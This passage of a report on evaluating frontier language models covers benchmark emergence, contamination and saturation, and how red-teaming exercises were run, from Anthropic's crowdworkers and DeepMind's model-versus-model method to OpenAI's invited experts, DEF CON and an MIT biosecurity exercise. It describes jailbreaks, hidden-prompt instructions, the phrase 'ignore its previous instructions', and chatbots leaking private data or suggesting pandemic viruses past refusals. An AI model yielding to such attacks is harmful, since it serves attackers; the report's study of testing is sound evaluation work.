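An outsider could not have made such forecasts for GPT-4, because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor the amount of computation used to train it. A government could have paid to test the four GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API and drawn a curve through the results, but it would not have known how far to extend the curve to predict GPT-4's performance.

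### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Under this definition, nobody could predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, the BIG-bench arithmetic task, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters), and then scores jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA jumped similarly at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). The same pattern appeared in unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

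The case most relevant to a regulator involves a different test, Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design was at fault and suggested trying another. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of broadly the same design. An official who had relied on the GPT-3 result and the researchers' explanation would have wrongly concluded that larger models of this kind would also fail.

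Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A rule that required testing only above a certain size could therefore have missed an ability in a smaller model.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

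Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, and the scoring rule, called exact match, gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is:

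P(all ten right) = p¹⁰

The average number of wrong tokens is 10 × (1 − p). The table compares the two measures as a model improves.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Between the first two rows, the number of wrong tokens falls from five to two, but the exact-match score rises only from almost nothing to 11%. Between the second row and the last, a gain of 0.15 in per-token accuracy raises the score from 11% to 60%. Anyone who looked only at exact match would conclude that the ability had appeared late and quickly.

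A small test makes the effect stronger. If the model has a 0.50 chance of getting each token right, it gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. The evaluator would then record that the model can't do the task at all. This calculation assumes that mistakes on neighbouring tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the curves they get from this assumption look much like the published ones.

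The researchers tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, with multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the scores on longer answers jumped. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct the same answers, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match.

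The broader evidence came from BIG-bench, where at most five of the 39 preferred scoring rules ever produced a jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise, so a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 may not change the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared.

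### What the objection leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models never gain abilities suddenly, and the dispute continued after their paper, partly over what counts as a jump. They searched BIG-bench with a formula that roughly divides the total rise in score by the median step between one model size and the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, applies the formula to four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is a 70-point jump.

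Other researchers found sudden changes without using all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Results began to improve sharply once loss fell below a certain level, under both accuracy and the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained copies of small models that differed only in random starting conditions and tested them on adding longer numbers. The copies' scores fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. Two of these three studies used small models, so they show that sudden change is possible but not how often it happens in frontier models.

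The scoring objection is convincing for arithmetic and many BIG-bench tasks. But it matters less to a government than it might seem, because exact match is often the right test of whether an ability is useful. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong line may not run. If a model goes from 11% to 60% on complete answers, its users have a new tool, even if the underlying probabilities rose smoothly.

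The objection suggests that evaluators might get earlier warnings by tracking partial progress before models can produce complete answers. Wei and colleagues had already tried something similar on six BIG-bench tasks. Loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers could not use this to predict the size at which scores would rise sharply, so an evaluator could have seen that a model was approaching the ability without knowing how close it was.

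The GPT-4 API also limited which metrics outsiders could compute directly. It returned text, which is enough to count wrong digits, but not the probabilities that the Brier score requires. An outsider could have estimated the probabilities by asking each question many times and counting how often each answer appeared, but this would have multiplied the cost.

Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test of forecasting from BIG-bench results. They collected 56,143 results from six model families and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, number of parameters, task and number of examples in the prompt. On a random tenth of the results hidden from it, the network explained more than 95% of the variation in scores and was typically off by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Emergent tasks were only slightly harder to predict than the others.

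This was an easy version of the problem, because the network might have to predict a model's score with two examples in the prompt when it already had the same model's scores with one and three. When the researchers hid whole model families and whole tasks together, the share of variation explained fell to 86%. Larger models were harder to predict, and the network sometimes forecast jumps that did not happen. In most of the experiments, the network also filled gaps in the results of existing models instead of predicting the results of bigger ones. A government could have used such a tool to save money on testing, but not to get warnings about models that nobody had trained yet.

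### Test questions in the training data

All these comparisons assume that the model works out its answers. If test questions or answers appear in its training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may instead reproduce what it memorised. BIG-bench was especially exposed to contamination because its tasks were public and developers collect much of their training text from the internet.

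The organisers tried to prevent this with a canary string, a long, unique sequence of characters placed in the task files. Developers could search their training data for the string and discard every document that contained it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, describes how other benchmarks copied the idea, often by including the BIG-bench string in their own. But the method relies on developers knowing about the string and filtering for it. It also fails if someone copies a question to another website without the string.

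OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its GPT-4 technical report that portions of BIG-bench had been mixed into the training set by mistake, so it left BIG-bench out of its reported results. The report does not name the affected tasks. As a result, the best-known project for tracking abilities across model sizes had no official result for the most important model of the period.

Outsiders knew of the contamination only because OpenAI told them. *Added Contamination Evidence from GPT4 Tech Report using String matching on GPT-4* summarises the company's own check, which strips spaces and symbols from a test question, picks three random 50-character stretches and searches the training data for them. Nobody can run this search without the data, and OpenAI had published no details of how it built the dataset. Even with the data, the search would miss reworded or translated questions.

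Through an API, an outsider could look only for indirect signs that a model had trained on test questions. One approach is to compare its results on old and new questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes how a user tried GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model solved all ten of the problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan made the same comparison between whole datasets released before and after developers had gathered a model's training data. A large gap suggests that the model trained on the older questions, but the newer ones may also be harder. The method also can't show which BIG-bench tasks GPT-4 had trained on, since the organisers released them all at around the same time.

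Evaluators can also ask the model for the canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 could both reproduce it. The base model could also recite large portions of the code for some tasks, including simple arithmetic. Reciting a task is strong evidence of contamination, but reciting only the string is weaker evidence because web pages that discuss BIG-bench may also quote it. A model's failure to recite either proves little, since it may be unable to repeat a text it trained on, or its developer may have fine-tuned it not to.

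A government's best defence was to write new questions and keep them secret. Even then, testing through an API meant sending the questions to the developer's servers, so officials would have needed the company to promise not to train on them.

### How quickly models outgrew the tasks

Also in 2022, researchers narrowed BIG-bench down to BIG-bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. They also dropped tasks that had too few examples, no human baseline or a complicated scoring rule, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this left 6,511 questions.

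The models had failed partly because the prompts required an immediate answer. They did better with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show intermediate steps and the model writes out its own before answering. The early results had therefore understated what existing models could do.

BIG-bench Hard would have been cheap to run. Its questions average about 700 characters, or roughly 175 tokens. With three short examples in each prompt, the whole set comes to about 4.6 million tokens, which would have cost around $140 at GPT-4's launch price, plus the charge for the replies. But the score would have been hard to interpret. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 did about as well as people or better on 17 of the 23 tasks. The tasks all come from BIG-bench, though, and outsiders didn't know which portions of it were in GPT-4's training data,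 so they couldn't tell how much of the success was memorization.

By February 2025 the best models were getting more than 90% right, and developers had stopped reporting the test. Evaluators call a test saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good models from better ones. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) explains that scores were this high only partly because models had improved. Eight of the 23 tasks had just two possible answers, so guessing alone earned a fair score. Most questions were short and took only a few steps, and some had shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, three line-drawing commands always meant a triangle, so a model could get the answer by counting commands without understanding the figure.

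Kazemi and colleagues, mostly at Google, replaced each task in BIG-bench Hard with a harder one that tested a similar skill. They tried every new task on two Gemini models and kept revising it until both scored below 70%. For example, one original task asked whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" were true. Making the expressions longer didn't help, because a model wrote a line of Python that gave the answer. The researchers then replaced some terms with statements of fact that Python could not evaluate, such as one about the capital of Canada.

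The new test also uses a stricter average, the harmonic mean, which a single very low score greatly reduces. A model that gets 80% on one task and 2% on another has an ordinary average of 41% but a harmonic mean of about 4%. By this measure, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8%, compared with an ordinary average of 23.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 44.8%, compared with an ordinary average of 54.2%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, got 76.5% on counting objects but zero on two other tasks, and its harmonic mean was only 6.8%. The reasoning models' advantage was also uneven. o3-mini was far ahead of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o at arithmetic and planning, but it scored 24.0% at recognising sarcasm, while GPT-4o scored 38.5%.

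Researchers still used BIG-Bench Extra Hard in 2026. *ReSyn* (2026) reports a score of 14.29% for a model with around 7 billion parameters after special training, and notes that many small models do little better than chance. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) uses the benchmark to check whether training in one field carries over to general reasoning, and describes even the strongest reasoning models' scores as modest. The launch scores are now a poor guide to how frontier models perform, because they come from models of early 2025. Even then, the best reasoning model scored more than four times as high as the best general-purpose model.

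A benchmark can also become less useful because of its own errors. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, which found faults that had remained after the experts' review, including tests that were too narrow or too wide. As models solve more of a benchmark, faulty questions make up a growing share of their remaining failures, and someone has to read each failure to find out whether the model or the test was wrong.

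## Red-teaming by academics, invited experts and the public

A benchmark can only reveal problems that someone thought to write a question about. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, which were meant to anticipate Soviet threats.

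Red-teamers invent their inputs as they go and follow up on replies that hint at a weakness, rather than asking a fixed set of questions as a benchmark does. They mostly produce examples of failures, which can reveal unexpected problems but, unlike benchmark results, don't show how often those problems occur. NIST, the American standards agency, later recommended red-teaming competitions because they show what a dedicated attacker can find, even when a model resists known attacks.

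Red-teaming a language model also differs from a security test of a computer system. Security testers look for faults in code, networks or hardware, and can usually tell whether they got in. People attack a language model with words, as Michigan Public (2023) reported from a public contest, and they may disagree about whether a reply is harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the company uses the term differently from traditional cybersecurity. Sven Cattell, who helped to organise that contest, later argued in a talk summarised by tl;dr sec that testing a model for bias or rude language isn't really red-teaming, because there is no adversary.

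### Paid crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to attack its models. Each worker wrote a short plan and then talked with a model, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the model gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Workers then rated their own success from 0 to 4. They did not know which of several models they were attacking.

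The workers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At those rates, pay for all the attacks would have been roughly $58,000 to $74,000, more than the API charges for all of HELM.

The most useful result was that a safeguard that had worked on a fixed test made no clear difference against the crowdworkers. The safeguard was a prompt containing 14 sample conversations, all helpful, honest and harmless, and Anthropic had earlier found that it made its models less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the fixed test was less hostile than a person trying to cause trouble. An official who had seen only the earlier result would have trusted a safeguard that did little against deliberate attacks.

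Two other safeguards worked better. In one, the software generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. This system was the hardest to attack, though often because it avoided the question. The other safeguard was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Larger models trained this way were harder to attack based on the scoring model's ratings, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

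The 35% success rate depends a good deal on who judged the attacks. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 attacks and scored them on the same scale. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, or 0.49 when the team reduced the scale to success or failure. A kappa of 1 means that raters agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree only as often as chance would predict.

Coverage was uneven too. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused a template to earn money faster. The team saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models' training data included some code. Anthropic's staff found a successful type of attack that was missing from the workers' data. When a worker asked for instructions to make a weapon, the team could not be sure that the worker knew enough to judge the answer.

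Anthropic published the attacks, the instructions and the statistical methods. Outsiders could repeat the procedure on any model they could chat with, or replay the published attacks on a different model. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* says that one of the company's red-teaming datasets has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. But replaying old attacks turns them into a benchmark, and developers can train a model to resist them.

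### One model testing another

A second method, from Google's sister company DeepMind, replaces the crowdworkers with software. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used three steps:

1. One language model writes a large number of test questions.
2. The model under test answers them.
3. A classifier, a program trained to recognise offensive text, marks the answers that fail.

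The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. To get questions, the researchers gave Gopher the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They collected half a million different questions, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) as offensive.

They then trained the question-writing model to provoke more failures. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of the answers were offensive, but the questions became less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Asking what someone would do if they were invisible worked well, so the training reinforced it. With other prompts, the chatbot also gave out real phone numbers as its own and repeated private text from its training data.

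In an earlier collection of questions from paid human attackers, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the questions Gopher wrote without extra training. Innocent questions can also produce offensive answers, and people trying to provoke a chatbot may not think to ask them. Perez and colleagues recommend using both human attackers and software.

An outsider could have applied the method to ChatGPT or GPT-4, because it requires only text from the target, and smaller models also wrote effective questions. At an average of 20 tokens per question and 50 per answer, half a million questions would have cost $70 on gpt-3.5-turbo and $1,800 on GPT-4. The GPT-4 run would have taken about 42 hours at the default limit of 200 requests a minute. The classifier is the weak point, because it can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. A classifier for insults also doesn't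 help find bad medical advice. *RICoTA* (2025) describes a method from 2023 that begins by exploring what a model does, so testers don't have to decide in advance what to look for.

### Academic tests of ChatGPT

Academics began red-teaming ChatGPT within weeks of its release. In *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*, Zhuo, Huang and colleagues (2023) used existing benchmarks and their own case studies to test the version of 15 December 2022 for bias, reliability, robustness and toxicity. They chose these themes after reviewing 305,701 tweets about ChatGPT.

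ChatGPT answered 90.4% of questions correctly on BBQ, the bias test, slightly more than an older OpenAI model with 88.3%. The comparison probably favoured the older model, which had five example questions in its prompt while ChatGPT had none. In the case studies, however, ChatGPT wrote biased code, invented facts, and misbehaved because of instructions hidden in a prompt. The researchers concluded that existing benchmarks missed many of the risks. Their evidence supports that, but they chose cases that were revealing, so the case studies can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour.

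Once OpenAI sold API access, academics could test on a larger scale. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) used the API's setting for standing instructions to tell the model to speak like one of 90 different people. Some personas made its output up to six times as toxic as usual. Stanford HAI's *How Trustworthy Are Large Language Models Like GPT?* describes a study in which newer GPT models were less toxic than older ones on standard benchmarks, but researchers could still easily mislead them into producing toxic text or leaking private information.

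Such findings went out of date quickly. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reported that a published method of getting around ChatGPT's safeguards no longer worked, and attributed this to a fix in an OpenAI update. Publication had probably made the product safer, but an official who read the paper that first described the method a few months later would have had the wrong idea of the current model.

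### The experts OpenAI invited

Few crowdworkers or students can tell whether a chemical procedure would work, so OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before it released GPT-4. It engaged more than 50 people from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, had experts probe them, added safeguards and repeated the process. It did not use a common scoring scale. OpenAI also had a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources.

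Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of the experts for the Financial Times. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If that was typical, 50 experts would have cost $50,000 to $200,000, which any government could have afforded. Access would have been harder to get, because the experts used versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI did not sell, including an early one with few safeguards.

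The chemist Andrew White connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, and got it to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Cybersecurity experts reported that it could explain some weaknesses in code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It could also draft convincing fraudulent emails if the user supplied background on the target.

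The experts tested successive versions, so they could see whether the safeguards were working. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher, was surprised by the detail in the model's early answers about cyberattacks on military systems, but she and other security testers found later versions considerably safer. Pakzad still found overt stereotypes in later versions.

This was the most informative test of GPT-4 before its release, but it was not an independent audit. OpenAI chose and paid the experts, and it acknowledges that the examples it published were cherry-picked and that the experts tended to be highly educated and to have ties to English-speaking Western countries. According to Murgia, the Nairobi lawyer Boru Gollo was the only African tester. The exercise excluded image input and custom fine-tuning, and OpenAI did not present it as a comprehensive evaluation.

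### The public event at DEF CON

The largest public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, by one of the organisers, says some companies had been interested before ChatGPT came out but lost interest once people online began publicising the chatbot's failures. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the event. A successful trial with students in March and support from the White House science office revived the plan, and the White House announced the event on 4 May.

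Eight companies supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as they could, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. One challenge was to make the model reveal a hidden credit card number, and another was to make it get a sum wrong. When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for judging. The organisers had arranged special API access so that repeated requests for forbidden content would not trigger bans by the companies' systems.

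The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. These totals give two very different success rates:

- 2,702 / 17,469 = 15.5% of all conversations
- 2,702 / 6,384 = 42.3% of submissions

The slides give the second figure as 45.39%, which doesn't match their totals. Neither figure measures how often the models fail in ordinary use, because participants were trying to make them fail. The second figure also leaves out every attempt that a participant gave up on.

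The same caution applies to the results for individual challenges. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths and 61% for invented places, but only 20% for excusing human rights violations. Participants found it much easier to get false statements out of the models than hateful ones. Asking a simple question that contained a false assumption often produced a false answer. When a participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, the chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of iron ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. Rumman Chowdhury, another organiser, argued that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe.

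Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) highlights the final report's related point that attacks are hard to distinguish from acceptable use. Many successful prompts asked for a poem or a story, and blocking all such requests would make a company's product much less useful.

The main drawback for a government was that outsiders could not compare the companies, which had agreed to take part on condition that their models were anonymous. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the final report's admission that the systems were not equivalent anyway. Some were research models with little safety training, and others had extra layers of protection. Staff from Google and Cohere, two of the companies tested, were among the report's authors, although they describe the analysis as independent. The companies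 had also negotiated a six-month delay before disclosure, which gave them time to fix problems but made officials wait for the results.

Judging was also difficult. At a rehearsal in July, one of the organisers could not grade some submissions because he lacked the cultural background to understand them, and he concluded that more than one person needed to decide the final grades.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office that the event had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to find new risks. He wrote this in the same month as the event, while the organisers were still analysing the results. The event proved that thousands of people could test several companies' models at once, and that a government could persuade competitors to take part. It was less successful at finding new problems, since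 people already knew that chatbots invent facts and do sums badly.

Later exercises were more focused. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers asked participants to look for major flaws in a language model rather than single prompts that got past its safeguards, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Singapore's government ran a challenge late that year in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages (Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025)).

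### What a clean record proves

One harmful reply proves that a failure exists, at least in that version of the model. A lack of harmful replies proves much less. Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of all prompts of some kind, and a tester tries n of them, chosen independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the answer is close to a simple fraction, known as the rule of three:

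p ≈ 3 / n

With 300 trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A service with a million such conversations a day could still produce 10,000 failures a day without contradicting the test. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

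A small failure rate also matters more when someone is trying to cause harm, because an attacker can try again. If a prompt works 1% of the time, a person who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

Red-team prompts break both assumptions behind the rule. Testers choose prompts they expect to work, so the prompts are not random, and the failure rate they find is likely to be too high for ordinary users. It can also be too low for a skilled attacker who knows a trick the testers did not try. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, the same chatbot failed on 3.7% of one set of questions and more than 40% of another, so a clean record on the first kind would have been weak evidence about the second.

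The prompts are also not independent. If 300 prompts consist of ten ideas with 30 variations each, and all variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has really run ten trials, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%. Something like this could easily happen when a few dozen crowdworkers write most of the attacks and some use templates.

Participants at DEF CON told a model to ignore its previous instructions 580 times, and it never worked. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.5%. But there were eight models, and if the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced only about 72, which gives a limit of about 4% for any one model. Participants also chose their own wording and had different goals, so the attempts weren't repeats of a single test. The result is good evidence that this old trick had become unreliable, but it isn't evidence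 about newer ones.

### The MIT exercise and the missing baseline

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes the most alarming outside test of the period, an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which people without scientific training asked chatbots to help them plan a pandemic. Three groups of three or four students and instructors had one hour to use GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, as well as GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open models. The test's main weakness was that participants might have found the same information elsewhere, in which case even harmful replies may have made little difference.

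In that hour, the chatbots suggested four viruses that experts consider among the most threatening. They also pointed the groups to published laboratory methods and discussed how to get materials and outside help. They refused only occasionally. Two groups got past these refusals with tricks they had found online, and the third group encountered none.

Soice and colleagues concluded that training with human feedback was not enough to keep dangerous expertise from malicious users. They recommended that outside specialists test every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it, and that developers remove the most dangerous biology papers from training data. They estimated that these papers make up less than 1% of those in PubMed, a large database of medical research.

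The exercise is convincing evidence that the safeguards of early 2023 were weak, because three groups working separately all obtained answers that the developers would not have wanted their chatbots to give. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots made an attack more likely. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the chatbots missed an important obstacle to obtaining one of the viruses. The researchers wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They also described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records, and published it because they found the results worrying.

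The exercise had no control group of similar people who spent an hour on the same assignment with a search engine instead of chatbots. The participants could also use search engines on their own devices during the test, so some of what they found may not have come from the chatbots. They had also heard experts talk about biological risks earlier in the course, which may have helped them ask good questions.

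*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), from the same month, called it an open question whether the language models of the time taught dangerous subjects better than search engines did. It gave reasons to think they might. A model can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and mention problems the user didn't know to ask about, while a search engine is of little help to someone who doesn't know what to search for. These mechanisms are plausible, but their effect still had to be measured.

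OpenAI had made a partial comparison before releasing GPT-4. Experts researched a set of questions about weapons using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They found that research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases saving several hours without losing accuracy. But many of the model's answers were too vague to use, and longer ones were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI did not report how many questions or people the comparison involved. The testers were also experts, who can spot a wrong answer, while a beginner might save as much time but follow bad instructions.

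Later researchers addressed the problem with uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. In the simplest design, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give them the same task. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and the model. Judges who don't know which group produced which answer then score the results:

uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

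The RAND study of biological attack planning compared teams in this way, and its finding of no significant help is one answer to the question the MIT exercise left open. But like a clean red-team record, that finding is limited, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 50% of people complete a task with the internet alone and 60% complete it with a model. By the standard formula, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Scoring the quality of each answer instead of just success or failure can reduce the number, but uplift studies still cost far more than an hour-long classroom exercise like MIT's.

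They also need a suitable comparison. A government worried about terrorists wants to know how much a model helps beginners, while one worried about hostile states may care more about how much it helps trained scientists. A model that gives little help to one group may save the other a lot of time.

### The cost and secrecy of expert testing

Anthropic found expert testing hard to organise even though it owned the models. Its 2023 account of evaluation problems describes a trial of what it called frontier threats red teaming. Specialists define how someone might use a model to threaten national security, probe the model at length, and then turn what they learn into tests that others can repeat. At the time, Anthropic considered the work "more art than science" because there was no standard process and two teams could get different results from the same model.

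Red-teaming takes more than paying testers. Even with ordinary crowdworkers, Anthropic had to build web interfaces, write careful instructions, store and analyse the data, and protect people from disturbing content. Results still varied with the testers' creativity and motivation. A government would have had to do most of this work itself, and its specialists in biological or nuclear weapons already had other jobs.

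Some national security tests require people with security clearances, who may not be allowed to discuss their findings with the developer outside a classified setting. The developer may then know that its model has a dangerous flaw but not know enough to fix it. Governments had an advantage in running these tests because they already employed cleared experts. But if those experts used a commercial API, their questions could have revealed to the company what the government knew or feared.

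Testing also carried a legal risk, because the law restricts who may possess or share certain information about weapons, and a model might produce some of it during a test. Anthropic asked governments for a legal safe harbour, which would protect companies from penalties when they test their models for such dangers with governments or other outside parties. The company had an interest in this protection, but outside testers would have needed it too, since a successful test could leave them holding restricted information.

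## Probing a model through its API

Outsiders could test a model through its API more cheaply than through expert red-teaming, which was hard to repeat. A program could send the model thousands of questions under the same conditions, and anyone else with access could run the same program to check the results. The main weakness in early 2023 was that the developer could change or withdraw the model at any time.

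### Designing a test

OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 passed the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked the claim by repeating the multiple-choice half of the exam. His procedure illustrates the steps that almost any test of a hosted model needs:

1. State a question that the test can answer. Martínez asked whether GPT-4 really got as many multiple-choice questions right as OpenAI's partners had found.
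2. Write the prompts. He bought official exam questions, converted them to plain text and used the partners' two wordings. Both told the model to answer as if it were taking the exam and to rank its top three choices. One also asked for reasons and legal sources.
3. Fix the settings. He used five temperatures between 0 and 1, to see whether more randomness changed the score.
4. Ask repeatedly. He ran each combination of wording and temperature five times, which made 50 runs.
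5. Score the replies by a rule chosen in advance, in this case the official answer key.
6. Record the exact model version, the date, the settings and every reply. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a different result later comes from a changed model or from a mistake in the first test.

The exam has 200 questions, so 50 runs come to 10,000 questions. With 300 tokens in each prompt and 100 in each reply, the runs would have cost $150 at GPT-4's launch price and taken an hour and 40 minutes at the default limit on tokens per minute.

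GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original study. Neither the temperature nor the choice between the two wordings made a significant difference. But accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5% when Martínez replaced a bare request to answer the question with a prompt that included sample questions and explained answers. An evaluator who tried only one of these prompts could have placed GPT-4 at either the 70th or the 95th percentile of people who take the exam in July.

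Asking the same questions many times doesn't remove all the uncertainty. For n independent answers and an accuracy of p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 10,000 answers and an accuracy of 75.6%, the margin of error is 0.8 percentage points, about the same as the one Martínez reports. But those answers came from only 200 different questions. To predict GPT-4's score on a new exam, the sample size should be closer to 200, which gives a margin of about six points. Repeating questions shows how much a model's answers vary, but it can't make up for having so few different questions.

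### The API and the chat website

Before ChatGPT had an API, entering a 10,000-question test by hand would have taken an evaluator 83 hours at 30 seconds per question.

The website also gave evaluators less control. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (2023), a survey of the difficulties of studying company-hosted models, notes that API users could set the temperature for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but website users could not. A company could replace the version behind its website without users noticing, and that version might differ from the one it offered through the API.

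The API was also safer for confidential test questions. From 1 March 2023, OpenAI by default no longer used API prompts to improve its models, but it still used ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. Typing a secret test into ChatGPT could therefore have contaminated the next model's training data.

For some purposes, the website was still the right thing to test. A health ministry that wanted to know what medical advice the public was getting from ChatGPT needed to see the website's answers, including the effect of any settings OpenAI had chosen.

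### What OpenAI's API returned

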